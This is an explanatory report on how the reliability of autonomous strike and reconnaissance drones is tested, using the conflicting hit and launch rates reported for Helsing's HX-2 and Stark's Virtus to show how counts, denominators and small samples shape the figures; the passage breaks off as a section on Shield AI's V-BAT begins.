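# How the reliability of autonomous military drones is tested, and why outsiders can rarely check it

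## What reliability means for an autonomous drone and how it is measured

An autonomous military drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software does part of the work that a pilot would otherwise do by remote control. Some drones carry cameras and return after their flight. Strike drones, or loitering munitions, carry a warhead and destroy themselves when they hit a target. Drones have become mass-produced goods since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, a weekly newsletter on the drone war, that Ukraine alone allocated around €30 billion in 2026 to buy 9 million of them. Human pilots still fly most drones, but software is taking over more of the job, so buyers increasingly need to know how often the software fails.

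Reliability is the probability that a system does its job under stated conditions for a stated time or mission. If a drone hits nine out of ten parked trucks on a clear day, that result is evidence of its reliability only in those conditions. Testers need separate flights to find out how it would do at dusk, against trucks under netting, or under jamming (radio interference that cuts a drone's link to its pilot or its satellite positioning). The drone's maker and the armed forces that buy it conduct most of these flights. Everyone else usually sees only a percentage in a press release or a leak, which can mean many different things without the details of the test.

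### From autopilot to choice of target

The word "autonomous" covers at least four abilities. The simplest is automatic flight, in which an autopilot holds the aircraft level and flies it from one programmed point to the next, normally using satellite positioning. Navigation without satellites is harder, because the drone has to work out its position from its own measured accelerations or by matching its camera image against stored pictures of the ground. In terminal guidance, software steers the drone through the last stretch to a target that a person has already picked, even if the pilot's link drops out. The most demanding ability is target selection, in which the software also picks the target.

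In a Swedish test in January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone running software from the company Scaleout detected several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission and started it, and a pilot stood by without stepping in. This account comes from InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which retells Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026). BAE's press release about the event did not mention the hit. Israel's Harpy has chosen its own targets since the 1990s, but it attacks radar transmitters, which, unlike a parked vehicle, give off a signal that a receiver can home on.

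Most drones still need a great deal of piloting in 2026. Steckler (2026) concluded in August that every uncrewed system still needed at least one pilot, and many needed a crew. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, the Carnegie paper in which this appears, draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and went on recruiting. According to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses now trail an optical fibre, up from about a fifth. A fibre solves the problem that autonomy is supposed to solve, because it leaves the enemy no radio signal to jam, but the drone still needs a pilot.

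*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from GovAI, the research institute where Steckler also works, similarly advises the American military to train and keep a large number of pilots for the foreseeable future. AI models small enough to run on a drone cannot handle many battlefield decisions, and larger ones are too slow for fast-moving tasks. GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best can run on most drones.

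Steckler's "every" looks too strong if Ukrainian investigators are right about a strike on 6 July. Two weeks after the Carnegie paper came out, the New York Times reported that a Russian drone with no antenna had killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Meduza's account of that report, *NYT* (2026), an operator programs the general target before launch, and the software picks the exact one on arrival, for example a propane tank. The evidence comes from one side of the war but is fairly concrete: a camera, an Nvidia minicomputer, no radio signals from any of the half-dozen drones in the group, and code that the experts said showed which kinds of target the software had been trained to recognise. By early December some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to a later issue of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026).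 These remain exceptions. Until this summer, Meduza noted, both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had chosen.

### The stages of a strike mission

To complete a strike mission, a drone has to launch, stay in the air, find its way, recognise the target, hit it and explode, and each step can fail in different ways. A launch can fail because of equipment that is not part of the drone. An American company's representative told Steckler that the catapults for medium and larger drones in Ukraine break after roughly twenty launches. Small onboard computers limit target recognition, and the best object-detection models that run on them perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Some of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia arrived but did not explode.

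Suppose that four stages each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another. The mission succeeds only if all four do:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

That is about 66%. If all six stages are 90% reliable, the figure falls to 53%. For a six-stage mission to succeed 90% of the time, every stage must be about 98.3% reliable. A maker can therefore truthfully advertise 90% recognition for a drone that destroys its target about half the time.

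Multiplying the stages' success rates gives the exact overall rate when each 90% counts only the drones that got through the stage before. If engineers measured the stages separately, such as the camera software on recorded video and the fuse on a bench, then multiplying the rates means assuming that the stages fail independently. The actual overall rate depends on how often the failures fall on the same missions. It is 90% if the same tenth of missions fails at all four stages, and 60% if every failure falls on a different mission.

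A drone's success rate depends on which stage of its mission is measured. Steckler cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. Steckler adds that the precision of those strikes remains low, so the 80% can't be treated as a hit rate.

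### Failures out of what?

A failure rate is failures divided by opportunities to fail, such as flights, launches or hours flown. The denominator often affects the rate more than the numerator does, but people argue about the numerator and forget the denominator.

A hypothetical unit tries to launch 100 strike drones. Ten never leave the launcher, and 20 more get lost or lose their communications link. The other 70 reach the target area, where 49 hit their targets and 42 of those explode. The hit rate is 70% of the drones that arrived, 54% of those launched and 49% of those the unit tried to launch. If only explosions count as successes, the last figure falls to 42%. The manufacturer could therefore report 70% and a sergeant in the unit 42%, both from the same results.

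Crash rates for reusable drones are often given per hour flown, but this measure depends partly on how long each flight lasts. Suppose one flight in 100 ends in a crash on landing. A drone that flies for one hour at a time then crashes once per 100 hours. If the same drone flies for ten hours at a time, it crashes once per 1,000 hours, so its rate falls even though the drone hasn't improved.

Deciding which failures to count against the drone takes judgement. If a jammed drone flies into a field, that may count as a failure of the drone or as a success for the enemy. A launch that fails because the catapult broke may be counted against the catapult instead. People also dispute whether crashes during tests should count at all. The pilot's effect is the hardest to separate from the drone's. One analyst quoted by Steckler attributed at least 80% of a mission's success to the pilot's skill, so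 a rate from an elite unit may mostly reflect the unit rather than the drone.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, the record of a workshop in Seoul, argued that testers should treat the human as a component of the system. In their example, an algorithm that is right 90% of the time can make for a more reliable system than one that is right 95% of the time, if it is easier to work with and users struggle to repair the other's errors. If users corrected eight in ten of the first algorithm's errors and none of the second's, for instance, the final results would be right 98% and 95% of the time. People also overrule machines that are right, and Helmer and colleagues note that testers often don't account for this.

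### Tests by engineers and tests by soldiers

Developmental testing is meant to find and fix faults while a system is still being built, so a crash at this stage may be useful if it reveals one. Operational testing puts the finished system in the hands of ordinary military users, in realistic combat conditions, to judge whether it is fit for use. American law requires such field tests of weapons, equipment and munitions.

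A success rate from developmental tests may be too low, because engineers push a prototype until something breaks and then repair the cause, or too high, because specialists flew the drone in decent weather with nobody trying to stop them. As an example of the second problem, Steckler cites the Switchblade, an American strike drone whose initial testing was too limited to prepare it for the jamming in Ukraine, where it underperformed.

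Passing tests does not guarantee that a drone will be reliable in service. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013, about a year after the contract, and then needed six years of development and assessment before the Navy could operate it. Even then, a series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months. Testing and evaluation also take up 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons, according to a RAND finding that Steckler cites.

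A force cannot decide whether to use a weapon from test results alone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs that people often treat as one. Testers produce data, evaluators judge the data against stated criteria, and someone outside the test organisation then weighs that judgement against need, cost and schedule. A government that is losing a war can reasonably buy a drone with a poor test record, so a decision to buy a drone is not evidence that it tested well.

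### How many successes are enough?

Weapons tests are often short, so testers like to ask for a run without a single failure. The reasoning starts from a drone that is only just good enough. If its true reliability is R, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The tester picks a confidence level C, say 95%, and demands a run so long that a drone with reliability R or worse would manage it at most 5% of the time. In symbols, Rⁿ must be no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

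n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to the next whole number. For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, that is −2.996 divided by −0.105, or 28.4, so 29 straight successes. For 99% reliability it is 299.

| Reliability to show | Successes in a row, 90% confidence | Successes in a row, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of tests needed by about ten. By the same formula, the single reported hit in the Swedish demonstration supports a reliability of at least 5%. Demonstrations are only meant to show that something is possible, so the low figure is not a criticism.

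A single failure in the 29 flights means the test no longer shows 90% reliability. To allow for one failure, a tester needs 46 flights and has to choose that plan before the first flight. A tester who instead keeps flying until 29 flights in a row succeed will eventually get that result, even with a mediocre drone.

When a test series contains failures, as most do, the useful tool is a confidence interval, the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the results of a limited number of trials. If a drone hits in 18 of 20 attempts, the measured rate is 90%, but a drone with a true rate of 70% or 98% could also produce that result. The 95% interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 90 hits in 100 attempts, it narrows to about 82% to 95%. The "95%" describes how often the method works, meaning that a tester who calculated such an interval after every series would capture the true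 rate in about 95 series out of 100.

This makes it hard for buyers to compare drones. A rival drone with 15 hits in 20 has an interval of about 51% to 91%, which overlaps heavily with the first drone's, so the rival could still be the better machine. The interval also accounts only for luck. If the maker picked easy targets, the range is wrong even if it is narrow.

Money is not the main obstacle to longer tests of cheap drones. Ukraine's 2026 budget averages roughly €3,300 per drone, so 299 drones at that price would cost about €1 million.

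### What AI changes

The formula assumes independent trials. This is a fair approximation for a motor or a fuse, because a bad solder joint in one drone doesn't affect the next, but a poor one for software that interprets images.

If a drone's recognition software always fails in fog and never otherwise, and one day in ten is foggy, its reliability over the year is 90%. Testers who fly it once on each of 29 randomly chosen days have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If they make all 29 flights on one randomly chosen day, there is a 90% chance that every flight succeeds. The same formula is applied to both series, even though the second is in effect one trial repeated 29 times.

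According to Steckler, navigation by camera works poorly in low visibility, such as fog, and in surroundings that change quickly. It works best for aircraft that fly high enough to compare the ground with satellite images, and the small drones near the front fly too low for that. The enemy can also hide or disguise targets. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, fake bunkers and smoke, and American marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Light matters too. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska suspect that Russia's recent daytime attacks serve partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems, although the drones do better at night.

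A careful tester would want a separate set of flights for each combination of conditions. Three kinds of light, three kinds of terrain, decoys or none, and jamming or none make 36 combinations. At 29 flights each, that is 1,044 flights to support a claim of only 90% reliability. Those flights would still cover only the conditions that testers thought of, and an enemy who learns what confuses the software will create new ones.

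Every copy of the software also has the same faults. If ten drones each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they share a flaw triggered by conditions that occur 10% of the time, the chance is one in ten. Sending more drones reduces the risk of total failure only when the failures are independent. A shared radio service can also make drones fail together, even when nothing is wrong with the individual drones. In November Kryzhanivska passed on a report that, three days into new speed restrictions on the Starshield satellite service, 100% of the Ukrainian missions using it had failed.

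Updates are the other difficulty. A new version can repair a flaw across a whole fleet overnight, but it can also break something that worked. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in self-driving cars that developers had trained on crash data. The cars learned to swerve so hard that they crashed more. The American missile-defence system THAAD, a much older design, failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020. Strictly speaking, the 299 successes are evidence only of the reliability of the software version used in those flights.

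Richard and colleagues, who study AI agents for command and control rather than drones, argue more generally that evidence from testing a particular article under particular conditions supports a claim about the system in service only as far as someone can argue that the two correspond. Unlike a drone that flies once, their agents carry memory from one task to the next and so change without any update. They propose making more limited claims, for a bounded set of missions, and giving the evidence an expiry date, which would also work fairly well for drones. Boardman likewise told the Seoul workshop that testing must be repeated whenever the context of use changes, in the theatre of war if necessary.

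Helmer thought that the goals of testing had not fundamentally changed, and that many of these problems already exist for older systems. That seems right, since a missile seeker from the 1980s also had to deal with bad weather and decoys, but AI generally needs far more trials. A test that includes human operators can find tens of participants at best, and nobody has shown how to close that gap.

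### A crash, a miss and a wrong target

Two drones can have the same success rate even if one's failures do more harm. Suppose each completes 80 out of 100 missions. The first drone's 20 failures all end in empty fields. The second drone crashes five times, misses its target five times, and hits a bus, an ambulance or a farmer's tractor ten times.

The three kinds of failure need separate counts, partly because they affect different people. The owner loses a drone in a crash and usually fails the mission after a miss, while a strike on the wrong thing harms whoever was there. The rates also need different denominators. Crashes are measured per flight or hour flown, and misses per attack. Wrong strikes depend on how many buses, tractors and other non-targets come into the camera's view, so tests on a range with one tank and no traffic provide almost no evidence about them.

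Improving one measure of reliability can worsen another. Recognition software typically gives each object a score and treats it as a target if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but attack more tractors. Raising it has the opposite effect, and the drone more often returns or runs out of fuel with its warhead unused. An engineer can quickly raise the hit rate by lowering the threshold, and a buyer who sees only the hit rate will think the drone has improved.

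Misidentification, which means treating a person or object as a lawful target when it is not one, is only one of the ways a drone can kill bystanders. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that a drone in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments across the area. Three people died. The attacker would record a launch, a flight, a detonation and a miss, but the software may have recognised exactly what it had learned to recognise.

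Jamming can make a drone hit something other than its intended target. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reported that, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, electronic defences over Kyiv were forcing Russian drones to select targets with their onboard systems. In Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (2026), he says that drones thrown off course hit whatever is beneath them. The drones seem to use two different programs. In *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, Beskrestnov explained that the standard program keeps a jammed drone searching for as long as it has fuel, while another makes it strike anywhere. On 3 December a Russian jet drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in the Obolon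 district of Kyiv and killed at least four people. The damage alone does not show whether an operator chose that roof, the drone missed another target, or the software chose the roof.

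## Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus: conflicting success rates for the same drones

In February 2026 Germany's parliament approved two models, Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus, as the first strike drones for the country's armed forces, the Bundeswehr. In the four months before the vote, newspapers, officials and Helsing had put the HX-2's success rate at 25%, 36%, above 90% and 100%, and the Virtus's at zero and above 90%. Most of these figures are probably honest counts of different things.

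Investors value Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, at about €12 billion. Its HX-2 drone weighs 12 kg, takes off from a catapult and flies up to 100 km. At the unveiling, Helsing (2024) promised that AI would make the drone resistant to jamming. Stark is a Berlin company founded in 2024. Its Virtus drone takes off vertically, has a similar range and, according to The Jerusalem Post, can fly back to its operator if it finds no target. Both drones work in roughly the same way, according to Defense News (2026). The software proposes targets, a person approves one, and the drone locks on and dives into it.

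### Four misses by the Virtus

In October 2025, the Virtus missed all four strikes it attempted in front of British and German soldiers, according to DroneXL (2025), citing the Financial Times. Two of the attempts took place near Munster, Germany, where one drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into a wood. Helsing's HX-2 flew in a secret comparative trial at Munster the same month and reportedly scored 17 hits in 17 launches, according to Kohanets and Frolova in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*.

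The other two misses happened in Kenya, at a British Army exercise called Haraka Storm. Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the exercise, most of them anonymous. They described 35-degree heat and rain that flooded the roads. Stark launched two of the four drones it brought, and one person said both missed "considerably". The organisers wanted soldiers to try out the equipment, but Stark refused to let them fly the Virtus and would not risk its other two drones, according to Financial Times sources quoted in The Jerusalem Post. In effect, Stark ran a developmental test at an event that the army had planned as something closer to an operational test.

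Stark's spokesperson replied that both exercises were experimental and that the company had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. A Virtus that doesn't attack can land and fly again, so the two drones launched could have flown that many missions before their two attempted strikes. Stark therefore did well by the number of missions flown, even though it hit no targets. The spokesperson added that the version in Ukraine works differently, using a separate reconnaissance drone to find the target, and that Stark was still adapting the British and German versions.

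Many of the people Resilience Media spoke to defended Stark, including its competitors. A source in Britain's Ministry of Defence found it "refreshing to see actual range tests" instead of claims that are hard to verify. Someone close to the ministry said that an established contractor might have the same trouble at this stage, but in private at its own test centre. That seems fair, and it means Stark's zero looks bad partly because it failed in public. The competitors also had a stake in defending Stark, because one start-up's failure makes armies warier of all start-ups. The investor Nicholas Nelson was less forgiving and called "fake it till you make it" dangerous in defence. A buyer still needs later flights to know whether Stark's engineers have fixed the faults.

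### The HX-2 at the front

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported on a German defence ministry presentation about the drones that Helsing supplies to Ukraine at Germany's expense. *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk) reports that a unit under General Gunter Schneider, head of the ministry's armed forces department, compiled the presentation and dated it 20 November 2025. When Ukraine's 14th Regiment tested the HX-2 at the front, only 25% of the drones could launch, according to Kyiv Post, citing Bloomberg. Three people blamed mechanical problems with the catapult, according to Espreso. Steckler heard a similar complaint about the catapults of other drones in Ukraine.

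The 25% is therefore a launch rate, not a hit rate. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts, so it could mean one launch in four attempts or 25 in 100.

According to the presentation, the drones were also missing AI components. Helsing was supposed to provide midcourse guidance (steering the drone on its way), visual target acquisition (finding targets in the camera image) and terminal guidance. Kyiv Post reported that the drones lacked the components for all three, while Espreso reported only that they "didn't have all features installed". An HX-2 with none of these functions has to be flown by remote control and needs its radio link for the whole flight. Three of Bloomberg's sources said that jamming near the front cut that link.

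Helsing said that it didn't know of the presentation, denied that the HX-2 often failed at take-off and called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging". It also objected that Bloomberg had relied on an unverified internal document, according to The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. A ministry spokeswoman said that the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Her statement leaves open whether the 25% is right.

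Bloomberg and Helsing also gave different accounts of orders. Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders and that Germany would not place any until Ukraine showed interest. Helsing (2026) answered the same day that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2, that the unit which tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved it for use at the front. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a regiment can ask for drones that its government has not ordered, especially when another government pays.

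Die Welt then published a count from a Ukrainian document that the German ministry had received. The HX-2 had hit its target in 5 of 14 cases (36%), according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. POLITICO saw the same count in internal ministry information, and its article also appears as ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026).

Reports of this count define success differently. Die Welt says the five drones hit their targets, POLITICO says they reached them, and Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* says they achieved the intended effect. None of the three makes clear whether the 14 include failed launches.

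The reports do agree on several faults. The video link was unstable, and the camera was fixed and had no zoom, so pilots had to fly dangerously close to identify a target and lost drones doing it. Militarnyi also reports a rigid touch control that forced risky manoeuvres. POLITICO attributes most of the losses to such technical problems, whereas Defence24 blames Russian jamming. These explanations may overlap, because jamming can make a video link unstable.

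The 25% launch rate and the 36% hit rate cannot describe the same attempts, because a drone has to launch before it can hit, so at least 36% of the 14 must have launched. Perhaps the 14 were only the drones that launched. If a quarter of all attempts led to a launch and 36% of those launches led to a hit, about 9% of attempts succeeded. This is only a guess, and it fits awkwardly with Helsing's statement to POLITICO that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front. It implies 56 attempts, so crews would have had to try many of the drones repeatedly.

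### "Above 90%", and the counts since then

In December 2025 General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking soldier, said that both drones had destroyed their targets with a probability above 90% in recent tests, and that this was enough to start buying them. Kohanets and Frolova cite Defence Express for his statement. The Bundeswehr released video from its Altmark training ground, where the drones attacked a truck-sized target, and announced that every participating manufacturer had scored direct hits.

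Breuer did not say how many trials his figure covered. A rate above 90% requires either no misses or at least ten hits in eleven trials, and ten in eleven has a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to almost 100%. Breuer is unlikely to have included the two misses at Munster, because the Virtus would then have needed at least 19 hits to exceed 90%. So the figure describes a repaired drone, a new count, or both. In January, Helsing claimed hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

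The best-documented result since then comes from Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise in Lithuania in May 2026. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* reports 15 hits and two near misses in 17 HX-2 flights, and attributes the count to the American military. RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* adds that the flights took place under active jamming. This is stronger evidence than Breuer's percentage because it gives the numbers of hits and flights and comes from a source other than the maker.

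Reports from Ukraine also became more favorable. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a crew near Pokrovsk said the HX-2 could identify targets on its own and, once the pilot had confirmed one, continue its flight autonomously. The drone evidently now had at least some of the AI that had been missing. The software still couldn't detect whether a target had already been destroyed, and the commander considered the HX-2 as vulnerable to electronic warfare as most other drones.

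The reporter watched the motor fail to start. The drone took off on the second try, but clouds had come in, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew aborted the flight. On its next deployment, in better weather and without the reporter, the crew hit a truck. That is one hit in one attack, one in two flights, or one in at least three launch attempts, depending on what is counted. Helsing told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and did not answer a question about the current hit rate.

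By August, soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade said that about 80% of launched drones hit their targets. They attributed the other 20% to faulty catapult launches or extreme signal loss, so the rate seems to include at least some failed launches as misses. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* takes these figures from a video by the state-owned outlet UNITED24 Media and does not give the number of launches. The soldiers had some reason to avoid criticism, because they were speaking on camera for a state outlet and an ally pays for the drone, but they did complain about occasional defects in propellers and launchers and about the small warhead.

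There is less evidence about the Virtus. UNITED24 Media's *A Nightmare for Russian Armor* reports multiple confirmed strikes in Ukraine since the summer of 2025 but doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how often the drone misses.

### What 4, 14 or 17 attempts can show

| Drone and test | Result | What counted as success | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtus, Munster and Kenya, October 2025 | 0 of 4 | Hit, per strike attempt | 0–53% (one-sided) | DroneXL |
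| HX-2, Munster, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | Hit, per launch | 80–100% | Kohanets and Frolova |
| HX-2, Ukraine, 2025 | 25% | Launch, per drone | No count published | Kyiv Post |
| HX-2, Ukraine, 2025 | 5 of 14 | Hit or arrival, per mission; unclear whether failed launches count | 13–65% | Militarnyi |
| Both drones, Altmark, December 2025 | Above 90% | Target destroyed; unclear whether failed launches count | No count published | Kohanets and Frolova |
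| HX-2, Lithuania, May 2026 | 15 of 17 | Hit, per flight | 64–99% | Militarnyi |
| HX-2, 59th Brigade, 2026 | About 80% | Hit, per launch, including some failed launches | No count published | DraftIDF |

Helsing told POLITICO that 14 missions, 5 of them successful, were too small a sample for reliable conclusions, and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. The first point is partly right. Fourteen missions can't establish that the HX-2 succeeds 36% of the time, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%, and a drone that succeeds 65% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 13% of the time.

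But a small sample can still rule things out. If the HX-2's true hit rate in those missions had been 90%, the chance of five or fewer hits would be the sum, for k from 0 to 5, of

C(14, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁴⁻ᵏ

where C(14, k) is the number of ways to pick which k missions succeed. The total is about 0.00000125, or roughly one series in 800,000. Bad luck therefore cannot reconcile the Ukrainian count with a rate of 90%. Nor does it easily explain the difference from Lithuania. If the drone had been equally good in both places, hits and misses would fall as unfavourably for Ukraine as they did, or more so, about once in 290 times.

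These odds assume independent missions, but the 14 in Ukraine may have shared a catapult, a crew or a software version. One persistent fault could have caused most of the nine failures, in which case such a poor result would be much more likely than one in 800,000. That wouldn't justify the 90% figure, though, because a fault that recurs from mission to mission is part of the drone's reliability under those conditions, and buyers want to know about it.

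The Virtus's four misses allow a wider range of conclusions. They are compatible with a true hit rate of up to about 53%, at which a drone would miss four times in a row in about 5% of series. At 90%, four straight misses would happen once in 10,000 series. Stark's drone almost certainly did not have a 90% hit rate in October 2025, but it could have reached that rate by December if the engineers had found and fixed one serious fault.

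Munster is the only place where published counts exist for both drones. The HX-2 succeeded in all 17 of its attempts there, and the Virtus missed in both of its attempts. If the drones had been equally good, there would have been a 1 in 171 chance that the two misses in 19 attempts were both by the Virtus. The HX-2 was therefore probably the better drone at Munster that month, but two attempts are little evidence for ranking the two companies, particularly if one of them was still changing its design.

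Longer test series would have cost little compared with the contracts. The tender that POLITICO saw covered 4,350 HX-2s for €267.7 million, or about €61,500 each, including simulators, training equipment and accessories. At that price, the 29 straight successes needed to show 90% reliability would use up drones worth about €1.8 million, or 0.7% of the contract.

### What could explain the gap

Failed launches and aborted flights could account for most of the gap. Suppose that 60% of missions end before the drone attacks anything, and that the drones that do attack hit 90% of the time. The overall success rate is then 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, so a general who counts attacks and a Ukrainian officer who counts missions could both be telling the truth. The faults reported from Ukraine fit this explanation fairly well, since a poor video link and a camera without zoom mostly cause failures before the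 final dive.

The version of the drone matters too. Defence24 reports that defence officials and company representatives attributed the 5-in-14 result to an earlier configuration, and the AI functions that DW found in use support their argument. Still, the HX-2 reportedly succeeded in all 17 attempts at Munster only weeks before the presentation about missing AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether Helsing flew a more advanced version in Germany than it sent to Ukraine, or whether Munster was easy enough that the difference hardly mattered. The documents that POLITICO saw do not show whether the Bundeswehr is buying the same variant that flew in Ukraine, and Helsing declined to comment on the differences, citing confidentiality clauses. Such obligations to a customer are normal, and the information would be useful to an enemy, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking an argument on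 which much of Helsing's defence depends.

Conditions at the front are worse than on a range because the jamming changes constantly, the flights are long, and the enemy shoots. Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025) compares the HX-2 to Russia's Lancet, and figures that include the Lancet give an idea of how far defences can lower a success rate. hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that Ukraine's general staff counted 7,947 Lancet and Molniya strike drones in the week to 4 November 2026 and said its forces had stopped 7,225 of them, almost 91%. Against such defences, even a drone that never missed would hit with only about 9 launches in 100. However, these are Ukraine's figures for its own defences, and Russia's may be weaker. Interception also explains little of the 5 in 14 if most of those losses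 really were technical.

The effect of training is harder to estimate. If pilots matter as much as Steckler's analyst thought, company specialists on a familiar range should get better results than soldiers with a new drone. Results also improve as crews gain experience and manufacturers respond to their feedback. The HF-1, Helsing's earlier and simpler drone, performed poorly at first, but a sergeant near Pokrovsk told DW that it now hits more than 50% of its targets there, after Helsing responded to soldiers' complaints.

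Finally, the published counts may each be accurate, but they are unlikely to be a fair sample of all the tests, because people chose which results to make public. Helsing published its best tests, Breuer was defending a purchase, and the people who leaked the bad results presumably had their own reasons.

### What parliament required

These figures were already public when the budget committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, approved about €268 million for each company on 25 February 2026. The draft contracts allowed for up to €4.3 billion in total, according to The Jerusalem Post. The committee capped them at €1 billion each and required a new vote for anything beyond that, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). Lawmakers also required the defence ministry to report on progress, and the government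 can cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests, the formal trials it must pass before the Bundeswehr may use it.

The most important condition is that the Bundeswehr may buy drones from series production only after the model has qualified. Its firm orders up to November therefore covered only the drones needed for qualification, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Parliament paid for more tests and kept the right to withdraw, so it didn't have to decide whether to believe Breuer or the Ukrainian document. The ministry wanted speed, and runs soldiers' testing and training in parallel. Defense News wrote that this usually raises the risk, especially with new technology, and that lawmakers set their conditions for this reason.

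Both drones have passed every stage reported so far. In April they took part in a larger trial at the Ohrdruf training area, where the drones engaged fixed and moving targets. Spartanat (2026) described the results as positive but gave no figures. The Virtus then completed test shots with live warheads at the Bundeswehr's test centre in Meppen at the end of August, and the HX-2 did so in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026).

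According to a Bundeswehr press text in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), the drones had to hit their assigned targets reliably in these shots, and the warheads had to work on arrival. The text doesn't give the number of shots, the number of hits or the pass mark. Readers can conclude that the drones met a standard, but not whether it was 60% or 95%, or whether the Bundeswehr fired three drones or thirty. There is a military reason to withhold the hit rate, because Russia could use it to work out how many drones a German brigade needs for each target. That reason is weaker for the number of shots, which would show how thorough the test was and help an enemy much less.

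The overall qualification was still under way in November. The Bundeswehr planned to take its first deliveries before the end of the year, start training with them, and equip its armoured brigade in Lithuania from 2027. Denmark has moved faster with the Virtus. hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026) reported on 4 December that soldiers of the reconnaissance regiment in Varde had become the first Danish unit to finish operator training on it.

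## Shield AI's V-BAT: fifty crashes or ten mishaps

The disputed figures for the HX-2 and the Virtus are mostly hit rates. Shield AI's V-BAT is a reconnaissance drone that should return from every flight, so the main question is how often it crashes. In a Reuters investigation of June 2026, two people with knowledge of the matter said crashes had destroyed more than 50 V-BATs in 18 months. The company said its customers had had ten "operational mishaps" over roughly the same period. Both counts can be right, but neither is a failure rate, which would also require the number of flights or hours flown.

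Shield AI, a San Diego company founded in 2015 by the brothers Ryan and Brandon Tseng, acquired the V-BAT when it bought Martin UAV in 2021. The drone takes off and lands vertically, can fly for more than 12 hours and costs about $1 million. The US Coast Guard and Marine Corps fly it from land and from ships, according to Shield AI (2026), and more than half a dozen foreign militaries have bought it. In March 2026 investors valued the company at $12.7 billion.

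### Two fleets

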